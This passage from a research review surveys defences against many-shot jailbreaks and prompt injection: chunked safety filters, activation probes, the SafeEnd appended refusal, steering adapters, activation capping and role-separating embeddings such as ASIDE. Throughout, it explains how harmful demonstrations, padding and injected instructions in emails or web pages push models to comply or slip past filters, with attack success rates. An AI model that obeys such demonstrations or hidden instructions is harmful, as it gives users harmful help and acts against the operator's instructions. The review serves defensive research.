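Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words on the same six filters. They used part of their benchmark to choose the best setting for each filter, separately for prompts and answers and for each range of lengths. Not chunking was also an option. They also ran the filter on the whole text first and kept any "unsafe" verdict. They then tested these settings on the rest of the benchmark and on four other tests. The average score rose by 22 points, from 62 to 84. It rose by 20 points when they used the same settings at every length and for both prompts and answers, so most of the benefit came from chunking itself.

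The filters that dilution had weakened most gained the most from chunking. One of the Nemotron filters gained 40 points, while PolyGuard gained nothing and Qwen3Guard in strict mode gained less than two points. With chunking, all six filters caught every many-shot prompt, because any one of the hundreds of demonstrations could trigger a block. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because this test and one other contained only attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% on both.

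The price of chunking is more false alarms, because every chunk is another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless text of N chunks is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 32 chunks and a false positive rate of 1% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5%. The last column below gives the rate per chunk that would keep false alarms at 1% for the whole text.

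| Chunks | Harmless texts flagged if each chunk has a 1% rate | Rate per chunk needed for 1% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.13% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 0.03% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 0.008% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 0.0005% |

The last row roughly matches the case of a filter that reads a million-token prompt in 512-token chunks. The developer would have to raise the blocking threshold until the filter wrongly flagged only one in 200,000 harmless chunks, and it would then probably miss many attacks.

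In practice, a filter's errors are correlated. If it misjudges one page of a toxicology textbook, it will probably misjudge others, and a second false alarm on the same book does not increase the number of inputs wrongly flagged. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore lower than the formula predicts, but the errors repeatedly affect the same users, such as toxicologists.

Chen and colleagues measured a false positive rate at 32,000 words of 35% with 64 chunks of 512 words and 75% with 512 chunks of 64 words. The settings they chose for each length avoided the highest rates, but still raised the rate across all lengths from 17% to 29%. The rate could be higher on real documents, because they had removed any Wikipedia passage that one of their screening filters flagged. Larger chunks reduce false alarms but allow more dilution, so a developer has to choose the size by testing for both false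 alarms and missed attacks.

Splitting an input into chunks also removes context that might show a passage to be harmless. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the extreme case of judging one sentence at a time. On a set of online comments, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. A chunk of the forum moderators' prompt might contain several abusive messages without the instruction that explains why they are there, so a chunked filter that covers abuse would very likely block the prompt.

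A developer can relax the rule that one bad chunk is enough to flag a prompt. Ronchetti averaged the two highest scores in a prompt, which worked slightly better than taking the highest alone, though this could make the filter less sensitive to harm confined to one chunk. The other option is a cascade, in which a stronger filter reads the suspicious chunk together with the user's instructions.

The extra computation is easier to accept. Chen and colleagues' filters processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading would for 250-word inputs, and 2.9 times as many for 32,000-word inputs. Token counts probably overstate the extra work on long texts. The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the length, so many short readings need far fewer comparisons than one long reading. An operator can also run the short readings in parallel.

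### Sharpening attention

The other remedy keeps the text whole and changes the attention heads that find harmful passages. Chen and colleagues divided these heads' scores by a temperature τ before turning them into weights. If τ is less than 1, the differences between scores grow, so a token that had r times the weight of another now has r^(1/τ) times the weight.

In the earlier example, a harmful token had 20 times the weight of a filler token, and the passage received under 5% of the attention in 40,000 tokens of filler. With τ at 0.5, the ratio becomes 20², or 400, and the passage's share rises to 50%. This works without first locating the harmful passage. But sharpening has no effect on a head that weights all tokens equally, because its ratio stays at 1, and it would make a head that attends mainly to the first token of the prompt concentrate on that token even more. This is why Chen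 and colleagues sharpened only selected heads, between 1% and 10% of the total.

With settings chosen by text length, sharpening raised the average score by 13 points. The false positive rate rose from 17% to 22%, a smaller increase than with chunks, and the filters processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens. Sharpening was much less effective than chunks on the longest texts. At 32,000 words, the best single sharpening setting raised the F1 score, which combines unsafe recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 40 to 56, while the best chunk size raised it to 78. Sharpening also requires access to the filter's weights, so customers who rent a filter from another company can only use chunks.

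### Prompts near a million tokens

Chen and colleagues' longest texts would fill less than a tenth of a million-token window. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much longer prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks and tested them on single requests placed among large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless prompts in the same test averaged over 900,000 tokens. Most of the detectors were probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained only on short inputs. The other three were Gemini models prompted to classify the text.

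| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that weights tokens by attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, within 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
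| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe failed because it averaged the scores of all tokens, and 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 are only one in 9,000. If they each scored 10 and the rest scored −1, the average would still be −0.999. The second probe learned which tokens to weight more heavily, but it divided its attention over the whole prompt, so it had the same weakness as a text filter. The third took a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest result, so text outside the window could not dilute a harmful passage.

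Taking the highest score has the same disadvantage as chunking: a longer prompt has more places where a harmless token might score high by chance. One probe that used the highest individual scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, though a version with fewer heads flagged only 8%. The ten-token average probably helped by smoothing out isolated spikes. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as using windows, but training cost 22 times as much.

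The Gemini models' results suggest that dilution may hardly affect a sufficiently capable filter. Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks and 8.6% of the short ones, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did no worse on long prompts. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 55% of the long attacks and 11% of the short ones. The long and short tests used different requests, so small differences mean little, but Flash-Lite's gap is far too large to dismiss.

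Running a filter as large as the model it protects could double the cost of every request. The selected probe, which used ten-token windows, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest overall error by using the probe for most prompts and sending Flash the 8% on which the probe was least certain, though the margins of error were wide.

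## Counteracting harmful context while the model runs

When a filter misses an attack, an operator can still try to offset the prompt's influence without retraining the model, either by adding text to the prompt or by changing the model's activations while it runs. Anyone who assembles the final prompt can add text, even if another company runs the model. Changing activations requires control of the software that runs the model. As with stripping role tags, neither method protects a model whose weights are public.

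### Warnings and example refusals

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of added text against prompts with 205 demonstrations. Adding examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the prompt lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding a warning about jailbreaks both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Summaries for a wider audience focused on the warnings. *New AI hacking technique* (2024), from the security company Barracuda, describes them as the only method that seemed to work well.

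Anil and colleagues did not measure how the added text would affect people with harmless prompts. A warning that makes a model treat long runs of examples as a likely attack might also make it refuse to label abusive messages for the forum moderators. We also can't tell from a success rate at one length whether the warnings reduced the effect of each demonstration or only delayed the attack.

The two methods differed in placement as well as wording. All 205 demonstrations came between the example refusals and the request, while part of the warning came just before the answer. Later experiments suggest that placement mattered a great deal.

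### How demonstrations shift a request's activations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, returned to example refusals and found a much better place to put them. They first examined how harmful demonstrations affect two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They put 1 to 16 demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the request's last token. To compare these vectors, they projected them onto two axes that capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless requests.

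With one demonstration, the activations lay among those of harmful requests, which the models refuse. With 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, they moved steadily towards those of harmless requests, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that each demonstration adds a small, consistent shift, until the model no longer treats the request as one to refuse.

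The steady progression is good evidence that the demonstrations have a cumulative effect on activations. But a request's position on this map does not determine whether the model refuses it. With 32 demonstrations, twice as many as it took to move the activations fully to the harmless side, only 22% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report the same measurement with harmless demonstrations, which Kim and colleagues found can weaken refusals too. Some of the drift could therefore be an effect of any series of answered questions, harmful or not.

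### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the demonstrations to fine-tuning that lasts only as long as they stay in the prompt. Part of this argument uses an exact piece of algebra. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input a by a table of weights W when the model reads the request alone. Demonstrations earlier in the prompt change that input, through attention, to a + d. The layer's output is then

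W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²) a

The right-hand side describes a layer with the same input a but different weights. In this sense a prompt can have the same effect as a weight update, although the stored weights stay the same.

However, the equation holds for any text that comes before the request, including a recipe. It doesn't show that harmful demonstrations change the layer in the way that training on them would. To make that connection, Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat the whole context as one small training step on the N demonstrations. The activation for request x then becomes approximately

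Z*(x) ≈ Z(x) − (η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

Z(x) is the activation for the request alone, η is the size of the step, and Lᵢ is the model's error in predicting the i-th harmful answer. The gradients (∇) give how each quantity changes with the weights. The product is large when the weight changes that make the harmful answers more likely also strongly affect how the model represents the request.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues say they prove that demonstrations are equivalent to fine-tuning, but their derivation assumes from the start that the context acts as a training step, and then approximates the result. They acknowledge that this leaves out details of the architecture and of each model's safety training. They also don't report a direct test, such as fine-tuning a model on the same demonstrations and checking whether its activations move in the same direction as when the demonstrations are in the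 prompt.

The formula also doesn't explain why more demonstrations make the attack stronger. Dividing the sum by N turns it into an average, so 100 similar demonstrations would move the request no further than one, unless the step size grew with their number. The comparison with fine-tuning is useful for suggesting defences, but those defences need to be judged by their own test results.

### One refusal after the request

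If harmful demonstrations act like harmful training, a refusal in the prompt should act like a little safety training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a defence, SafeEnd, on this idea. It adds the same example after every user request, so that the example is the last thing the model processes before answering. The example is a request for help getting past security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal.

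Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because safety training teaches a model to give similar refusals to very different requests. A refusal should therefore push the activations in one direction, while the harmful demonstrations push them in scattered directions. The researchers do not measure the strength of either push.

SafeEnd was compared with several other defences on harmful requests from HarmBench. MTSA and MUSE are safety training methods that prepare models for attacks spread over several conversation turns. The last column covers an attack that escalates gradually from an innocent topic.

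| Model | Defence | Many-shot attack success | Gradual escalation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten example refusals | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MTSA | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MUSE | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeEnd | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 10.5% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ten example refusals | 9.8% | 55.0% |
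| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SafeEnd | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The gain against many-shot attacks was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where few of these attacks worked in the first place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues could not try MTSA or MUSE on that model because they had no access to its weights.

How well the refusal worked depended heavily on its position. On Llama-3.1-8B, many-shot attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end. The result for the start agrees well with the small effect Anil and colleagues found when they placed refusals first.

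These differences are hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning formula, which adds up the effects of the examples and gives the same total in any order. The simple Bayesian account, in which each demonstration multiplies the odds of compliance, has the same problem. In models like Llama and Qwen, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a refusal added after the request can affect only what the model computes later, including the activations from which it begins its answer. It can't move the request's activations back towards the harmful region, which is how Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe its effect.

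A simpler explanation is that the model imitates the assistant's most recent behaviour in the prompt. SafeEnd would then be using in-context learning to defend the model, with the advantage that its text comes last.

A model that imitated the last refusal too readily would also refuse harmless requests. On harmless requests that look harmful, SafeEnd raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate only from 9.0% to 9.2%, while MUSE raised it to 28.0%. On a second set of harmless questions, SafeEnd raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1.6% to 3.2%, which is still low. Scores on seven tests of general ability and long-document reading fell by at most 0.7 points on any of the four main models. The models evidently learned something closer to refusing similar requests than to refusing every request that follows.

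These tests don't include long prompts that contain harmful text for a harmless purpose. In the forum moderators' prompt, SafeEnd would place a refusal between message 301 and the label the moderators want. The prompt would then contain 300 examples of how to label abuse and one refusal, and it isn't clear which the model would follow.

SafeEnd's advantage over MTSA and MUSE also doesn't show that adding text works better than training, because neither MTSA nor MUSE concentrates on long runs of harmful demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the same Llama model on that kind of attack, and inappropriate answers fell to 4% or less. The two studies used different test questions and judges, but the results are close enough that an operator should choose on other grounds. SafeEnd is much easier to install because it needs no training, and it adds about 0.05 seconds to a request.

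### Checking the SafeEnd results

The paper's main table gives the number of demonstrations as 32, but its attack success rates do not match those in the separate test of prompt length. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B reached its highest rate, 63.5%, at 64 demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5%, the figure in the main table. The main table most likely lists each model's peak rate. If so, SafeEnd was tested against the strongest attacks in the range, but the improvement on Qwen was not measured at 32 demonstrations.

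The test of attack length is more informative because it runs from 32 to 256 demonstrations. SafeEnd showed no sign of weakening as the number grew. With it, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers 10.7% and 12.1% of the time at 256 demonstrations without a defence. With a defence, their rates stayed at or below 2.1% and 2.5%.

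But the attack prompts were short for their number of demonstrations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report an average prompt of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o and 4,357 for DeepSeek-V3, whereas 256 demonstrations took up about 64,000 tokens in Kim and colleagues' tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether SafeEnd works in a million-token window or near the end of a 128,000-token window, where some models' refusals broke down even with harmless text.

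Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier, judged whether the answers were harmful. In the *LongGuard* tests, it missed about a third of unsafe texts even when inputs were only 250 words long. If it also missed a third of the harmful answers here, the true success rates would be about 1.5 times the reported rates, both with and without SafeEnd. The defence would still look effective, although the rate on Llama-3.1-8B would be above 6%. Having people check a sample of answers would show whether this correction is necessary.

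Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SafeEnd against two conversational attacks on four models with two sets of requests, and the success rate was zero in all 16 cases. This result is surprising and deserves scrutiny, because about 4% of simple many-shot attacks still got through and one of the conversational attacks had succeeded every time against an undefended GPT-4o.

Those attacks adjust to the model's replies, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the added refusal and wrote the prompt to get around it. Such an attacker is realistic because SafeEnd adds the same published example to every request. The researchers recommend testing more adaptive attackers. Until someone does, the low success rates apply only to attackers who are unaware of the defence.

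### Choosing which examples to add

Fixed examples may not protect against every kind of jailbreak. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed set of example refusals against a jailbreak that the examples did not cover. The jailbreak's average success rate across three models fell only from 53.4% to 40.6%, and on one of them it rose.

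An alternative is to choose refusal examples separately for each prompt. The operator keeps a pool of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and, when someone reports a new jailbreak, adds examples of it with refusals. For each incoming prompt, a search model finds the most similar examples in the pool and puts them ahead of the prompt. In a pilot test, four examples of the right kind brought the jailbreaks' average success rate below 10%. For two of three new jailbreaks, the search found the right examples nearly every time once the pool contained 8 to 16 of them. An operator could therefore respond to a new attack within hours without retraining anything.

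The pilot used single disguised requests. Many-shot attacks would be harder for this system because the search model would have to match a prompt that might contain hundreds of demonstrations on unrelated topics. The system would also put the retrieved refusals at the start, where SafeEnd's example had little effect. An operator could move them to the end, but would then have to test the combination.

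Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, try to predict how much added text a defence needs. They studied models that accept images as well as text, and they assume that a model has a safe and a harmful mode. As in the earlier example with two kinds of assistant, each demonstration is evidence about which mode applies. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence adds up:

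L = L₀ + α·H − β·S

L is the logarithm of the odds of the harmful mode, and L₀ is its value before any demonstrations. H and S are the numbers of harmful and safe examples, and α and β are the average weights of one example of each kind. Suppose L₀ is −4, α is 0.5 and β is 1. Twenty harmful demonstrations raise L to 6, which makes the harmful mode more than 99% likely. Adding eight safe examples lowers L to −2 and the probability of the harmful mode to 12%. But if the attacker uses 100 harmful demonstrations, L is 38 even with the eight safe examples, and the harmful mode is practically certain.

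On this account, a long enough attack overcomes any fixed amount of added text, so the defender has to add safe examples in proportion to the harmful ones. In tests with up to 256 demonstrations, SafeEnd's single refusal worked much better than the formula predicts, perhaps because the formula ignores position. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues used at most 12 demonstrations, so their experiments can't show which prediction is right for long prompts.

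Within that range, more demonstrations did make attacks more successful. For text attacks on GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 11% with no demonstrations to 47% with twelve. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues also altered the text and images in their attacks. This may be why a few demonstrations had so much effect on a model that resisted a handful of plain ones in Polyakov and Kuznetsov's tests.

Adding eight safe examples to every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues therefore use a detector to estimate the risk of each prompt. Prompts with a low risk score pass unchanged, those with a high score get a refusal, and those in between get safe examples just before the final request. On one test set, this method reduced the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53% to 24%, compared with 36% when every prompt got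 safe examples. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell only to 71.5.

The defence is weakest against varied demonstrations. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues reason that examples on the same topic partly repeat one another, while examples on different topics each add new evidence. In their tests against Qwen3-VL-8B, attacks using eight text demonstrations from one category succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 59% for eight from different categories. They name highly diverse harmful contexts and stronger adaptive attacks as remaining weaknesses.

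The detector is also a filter, so a long prompt can make it fail. If harmless text dilutes the demonstrations enough to produce a low score, the system adds no safe examples.

### Changing the activations directly

Added text influences the answer only through attention, so it has to compete with everything else in the prompt. Steering avoids that competition by changing the activations themselves. In its basic form, the operator adds a fixed vector v to the activation h at a chosen layer:

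h ← h + α·v

Steering changes a model's activations to alter its answer, unlike a probe, which reads them to detect harm. It adds a vector v, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength. To make a model refuse more, researchers can compute its average activation on harmful requests that it refuses, subtract its average on harmless requests that it answers, and use the difference as v. The operator can add this vector at every token position, however long the prompt is.

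A fixed push also affects harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, therefore trained an adapter, a small addition to the model whose effect can vary with the text. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long statement of the values the company wants its models to have. The constitution is a different document from the list of harmful topics used to train Anthropic's filters. Claude Opus 5 generated about 18,000 documents from the constitution, mostly stories about an AI character who behaves according to these values, plus conversations in which an assistant advises on difficult dilemmas. Lowet and Kurzeja say that the training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

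They then trained the addition to make these documents more predictable to the model, keeping the model's own weights fixed. One version is a steering vector with a gate at every layer:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training sets the direction v, the weights w and the constant b. When w·h + b is negative, the gate is closed and the activation h stays the same. Otherwise, the gate pushes h along v by an amount that grows with w·h. The second version, a low-rank adapter, adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. This changes the effective weights, but the operator stores the adapter separately and can scale it or switch it off without retraining.

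Training on generated documents also teaches a model their style, which is unrelated to safety. To remove this effect, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second adapter on documents about careful practical work, such as gardening and home repair, and subtracted it from the first. Used alone, the adapters trained on practical work weakened the model's refusals in most tests, which fits earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can damage safety training. Reversing those adapters also weakened refusals, so the benefit of subtraction can't come simply from cancelling a tendency to comply.

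### Defending across long stretches of harmless text

In short prompts, a system message telling the model to refuse harmful requests defended the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, about as well as the adapters. Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system message and a jailbreak. The system message became less effective as the distance grew, and eventually the model resisted the attack less well than it did with the same padding and no system message. The adapters remained effective at every length tested.

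Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the difference to attention, which the model has to divide between the system message and the padding. An adapter does not depend on distant text because it acts on the activations at the positions where the model processes the attack and generates its answer.

This explains why a system message would stop helping, but not why it would be worse than having no system message. Perhaps the message's other instruction, to help fully with legitimate requests, still had some influence after the instruction to refuse had weakened. The result also comes from only one of the study's four kinds of jailbreak, because padding strongly affected the other three even without a defence.

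The system message's position could explain much of the adapters' advantage. Lowet and Kurzeja always put it before the padding, which SafeEnd's results suggest is the worst place for it. A reminder after the user's text would stay close to the answer however long the prompt was. The comparison therefore shows that adapters remain effective over longer prompts than a distant instruction does, but not whether they would do better than a warning or refusal at the end.

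### What the adapters cost

The adapters also helped against attacks that escalate over several turns towards a harmful request, but most of these attacks still succeeded. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B against two such attacks, which use different strategies. The adapter rows are averages over three training runs.

| Defence | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | Coding tasks passed | Tool-use tasks passed |
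|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% | 5% | 46% | 78% |
| Safety system message | 96% | 90% | 10% | 44% | 77% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 91% | 88% | 15% | 44% | 77% |
| Gated steering, after subtraction | 84% | 51% | 26% | 38% | 65% |
| Low-rank adapter, after subtraction | 75% | 59% | 24% | 25% | 64% |

The low-rank adapter nearly halved the model's coding score, and both adapters made it refuse about five times as many harmless requests in this test, though Lowet and Kurzeja call the side effects moderate. The side effects also varied widely between training runs. Two low-rank adapters, trained the same way but with different random seeds, raised refusals of harmless requests to 12% and 40%. An operator should therefore train several adapters and test each one, since the one put into use may perform much worse than the average.

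The operator can reduce these drawbacks by changing α. Lowet and Kurzeja found that a lower strength gave fewer false refusals but a weaker defence, and that the trade-off was fairly smooth. An operator could run the adapter at low strength for most users and increase it when a filter flags a conversation. This would be less disruptive than blocking the conversation, because a user flagged by mistake could still use the model, though it would be more cautious.

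The results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja saw smaller and more variable effects in the three other model families they tested. They did not test attackers who could optimise a prompt against the adapter.

The main gap in the evidence on many-shot jailbreaking is that the long test prompts contained harmless text and a single attack, not many harmful demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations might be harder to counteract, because they change the activations that the adapter works on. If each demonstration moves the activations a little further, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed over the first 16, an adapter that pushes with constant strength could eventually be too weak. The gated version could do better or worse, depending on whether the demonstrations open or close its gates. Testing the adapters on hundreds of harmful demonstrations would settle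 this.

### Limiting how far activations can move

Activation capping replaces the constant push with a limit. The operator chooses a direction v of length 1 and a lowest permitted value τ along it, then applies the rule

h ← h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v

If the limit is 2 and an activation has a value of 3 along v, the rule leaves it unchanged because it is within the normal range. If the value has fallen to 1, the rule adds 1, and if it has fallen to −3, the rule adds 5. Unlike a constant push, this correction grows with the drift.

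Researchers have proposed capping a model's movement along an "assistant axis", a direction that separates its usual assistant behaviour from the other characters it can play. This makes most sense against jailbreaks that draw the model into a different character. In many-shot jailbreaking, the demonstrations show a polite, organised and helpful assistant that differs from the real one mainly in what it agrees to do. A model could imitate that assistant without moving far along the axis, in which case the cap would never take effect. Before relying on capping, a developer should measure how far harmful demonstrations move the model along the axis.

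## Separating trusted from untrusted text inside the model

Steering and capping work the same way regardless of who wrote the text in the prompt. A deeper change would make the model's computation depend on the source of each word, so that an attacker's examples had less influence than the operator's. To stop many-shot jailbreaking, this change would have to bring the exponent for harmful demonstrations close to zero without altering the exponent for harmless ones.

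It is hard to reduce what a model learns from harmful examples without also reducing what it learns from useful ones if one mechanism produces both effects, as in Anil and colleagues' toy model. Weakening that model's single attention head would reduce what it learns from examples of sorted complaints as much as what it learns from examples of insults. Nobody knows whether real models also use one mechanism for both. Chen and colleagues, who developed SafeEnd, write that earlier studies showed that the attack works but did not explain why harmful demonstrations make a model comply.

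If attacks and honest prompts rely on the same in-context learning mechanism, a designer has to make its strength depend on something that differs between them. Filters and safety training already try to recognise the most obvious difference, harmfulness. The designs below instead use the source of the text, which is much easier to establish because the software that assembles a prompt usually has a record of where each part came from. But source is an imperfect substitute for harmfulness, because the same user can write 300 examples of sorted complaints or 300 examples of an assistant giving harmful help.

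Researchers developed these designs to stop prompt injection, in which a model reads a web page or email and follows an instruction that an attacker hid there. The designs aim for instruction-data separation, a model's ability to follow text given as instructions and to process text given as data without obeying it. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the model should summarise the email and ignore the order.

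### Why role tags are a weak signal

In an ordinary model, the word "write" has the same embedding in a system message, a user's question and a web page. Only the role tags around the text mark its source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, expect these tags to be a weaker signal in long prompts, such as a novel to summarise, because they make up so few of the tokens. They add that attackers who learn the tags can insert their own.

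Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that shared embeddings rule out perfect protection. Suppose someone sees one vector from inside the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if their vectors never overlap. If TV is 0.6, even the best method of guessing which kind of text a vector came from is wrong 20% of the time. Embeddings must overlap because instructions and data have many words in common.

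Pant and colleagues assume an overlap in later layers, where a vector also reflects the surrounding text, but they don't prove it. The assumption may be too pessimistic. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in ordinary models, and the probes became reliable after several layers. The theorem also rules out only perfect protection, and doesn't show how often protection fails, which an operator needs to know.

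Even when tags mark the source of a text, a model may rely on its writing style instead. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in five different role tags and trained probes to identify the tag from the model's activations. Since the text was the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct tags, the probes gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's. Writing style evidently had the same effect on the activations as a tag, and a stronger one when the two conflicted.

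Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

Ye and colleagues count many-shot jailbreaking as an attack of this kind, because a user's message imitates the assistant's earlier replies. A stronger role signal should help if the attack works mainly because the model mistakes the fake replies for its own. It would help much less if the model learns from demonstrations regardless of who wrote them. The evidence from Claude 2.0 favours this second explanation, since changing the role tags hardly affected the exponent and harmless examples followed the same kind of curve.

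### Adding an offset for each role

The simplest way to strengthen the signal is to attach it to every token. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to each embedding, with one vector for system text, one for user text, one for data and one for the model's output:

input = token embedding + role offset

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the embedding of "write" is (3, 1), and the offset for data is (0.5, −1). In a user's question, the user offset leaves "write" near (3, 1), while in a document the data offset moves it to (3.5, 0). Every token in a document gets the data offset, so the signal is present throughout even a long one. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the four offsets add 16,384 parameters, which the developer trains along with the rest of the model.

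Wu and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B, trained on ordinary instructions, against four ways of placing a stray instruction in the data. The model resisted 66% of these attacks with the offsets and 51% without. The gain was largest for fake completions, in which the data contains an invented answer to the user's request and then a new instruction. The model resisted 40% of these with the offsets and 5% without. Fake completions are the closest thing in these tests to a many-shot prompt, since each contains one fabricated exchange.

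Training on examples of the attacks had a larger effect. With this training and special markers around each part of the prompt, the model resisted 99.2% of attacks, and adding offsets raised this only to 99.8%. The offsets helped more when the researchers also inserted the stray text at the beginning of the data, a position the training had not covered. There, the offsets raised resistance from 83% to 90%.

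Wu and colleagues also tested harmful user requests combined with known jailbreak prompts. On Llama-3-8B, offsets improved resistance in all six categories of harm, by up to 18 percentage points, although the training data contained no such requests. This is encouraging for chat, but they acknowledge that their method offers limited robustness against jailbreaks that adapt to it.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

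ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaves those of instructions unchanged. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and applies the same rule to every pair:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The embedding (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The two vectors are at right angles, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, and both have length √10. Rotation therefore changes the direction of a word's vector as much as possible without reversing it. It preserves the vector's length and its angles to other rotated vectors, and it adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees on one model, and 90 degrees gave the best separation.

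A model has to learn how to use rotated embeddings, so Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction, an answer and usually some data. They started from models without instruction or safety training and included no attacks in the training data, so that any improvement would come from the design. For comparison, they trained standard models with markers and a prompt explaining which text was data, and other models with learned offsets.

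Zverev and colleagues measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores high if it carries out the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The gains from rotation ranged from 12.3 percentage points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 on Mistral 7B. The Mistral result should be treated with some caution, because the rate at which the model carried out instructions in the instruction part also fell, from 45% to 25%. They attribute this fall to a brittle test, and the model did no worse on a separate measure of answer quality.

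The next table gives average attack success rates across the six models. BIPIA and StruQ test attacks that hide instructions in data, while TensorTrust and Gandalf test a user's attempts to override the system message. The averages for the last two come from the results for individual models.

| Test | Standard model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
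| StruQ, familiar positions | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, new positions | 45% | 36% |
| TensorTrust | 45% | 37% |
| Gandalf | 56% | 47% |

Some of these averages combine very different results. On the StruQ attacks in familiar positions, the attack success rate fell from 47% to 8% on Qwen3 8B and from 33% to 10% on Mistral 7B, but by two percentage points or less on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Rotation lowered the success rate of direct attacks by 2.7 points in one further test and made no difference in another.

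In a further experiment, Zverev and colleagues rotated the embeddings of all the data except the injected instruction. The model followed that instruction almost twice as often as when it was rotated too, which indicates that the rotation itself made the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

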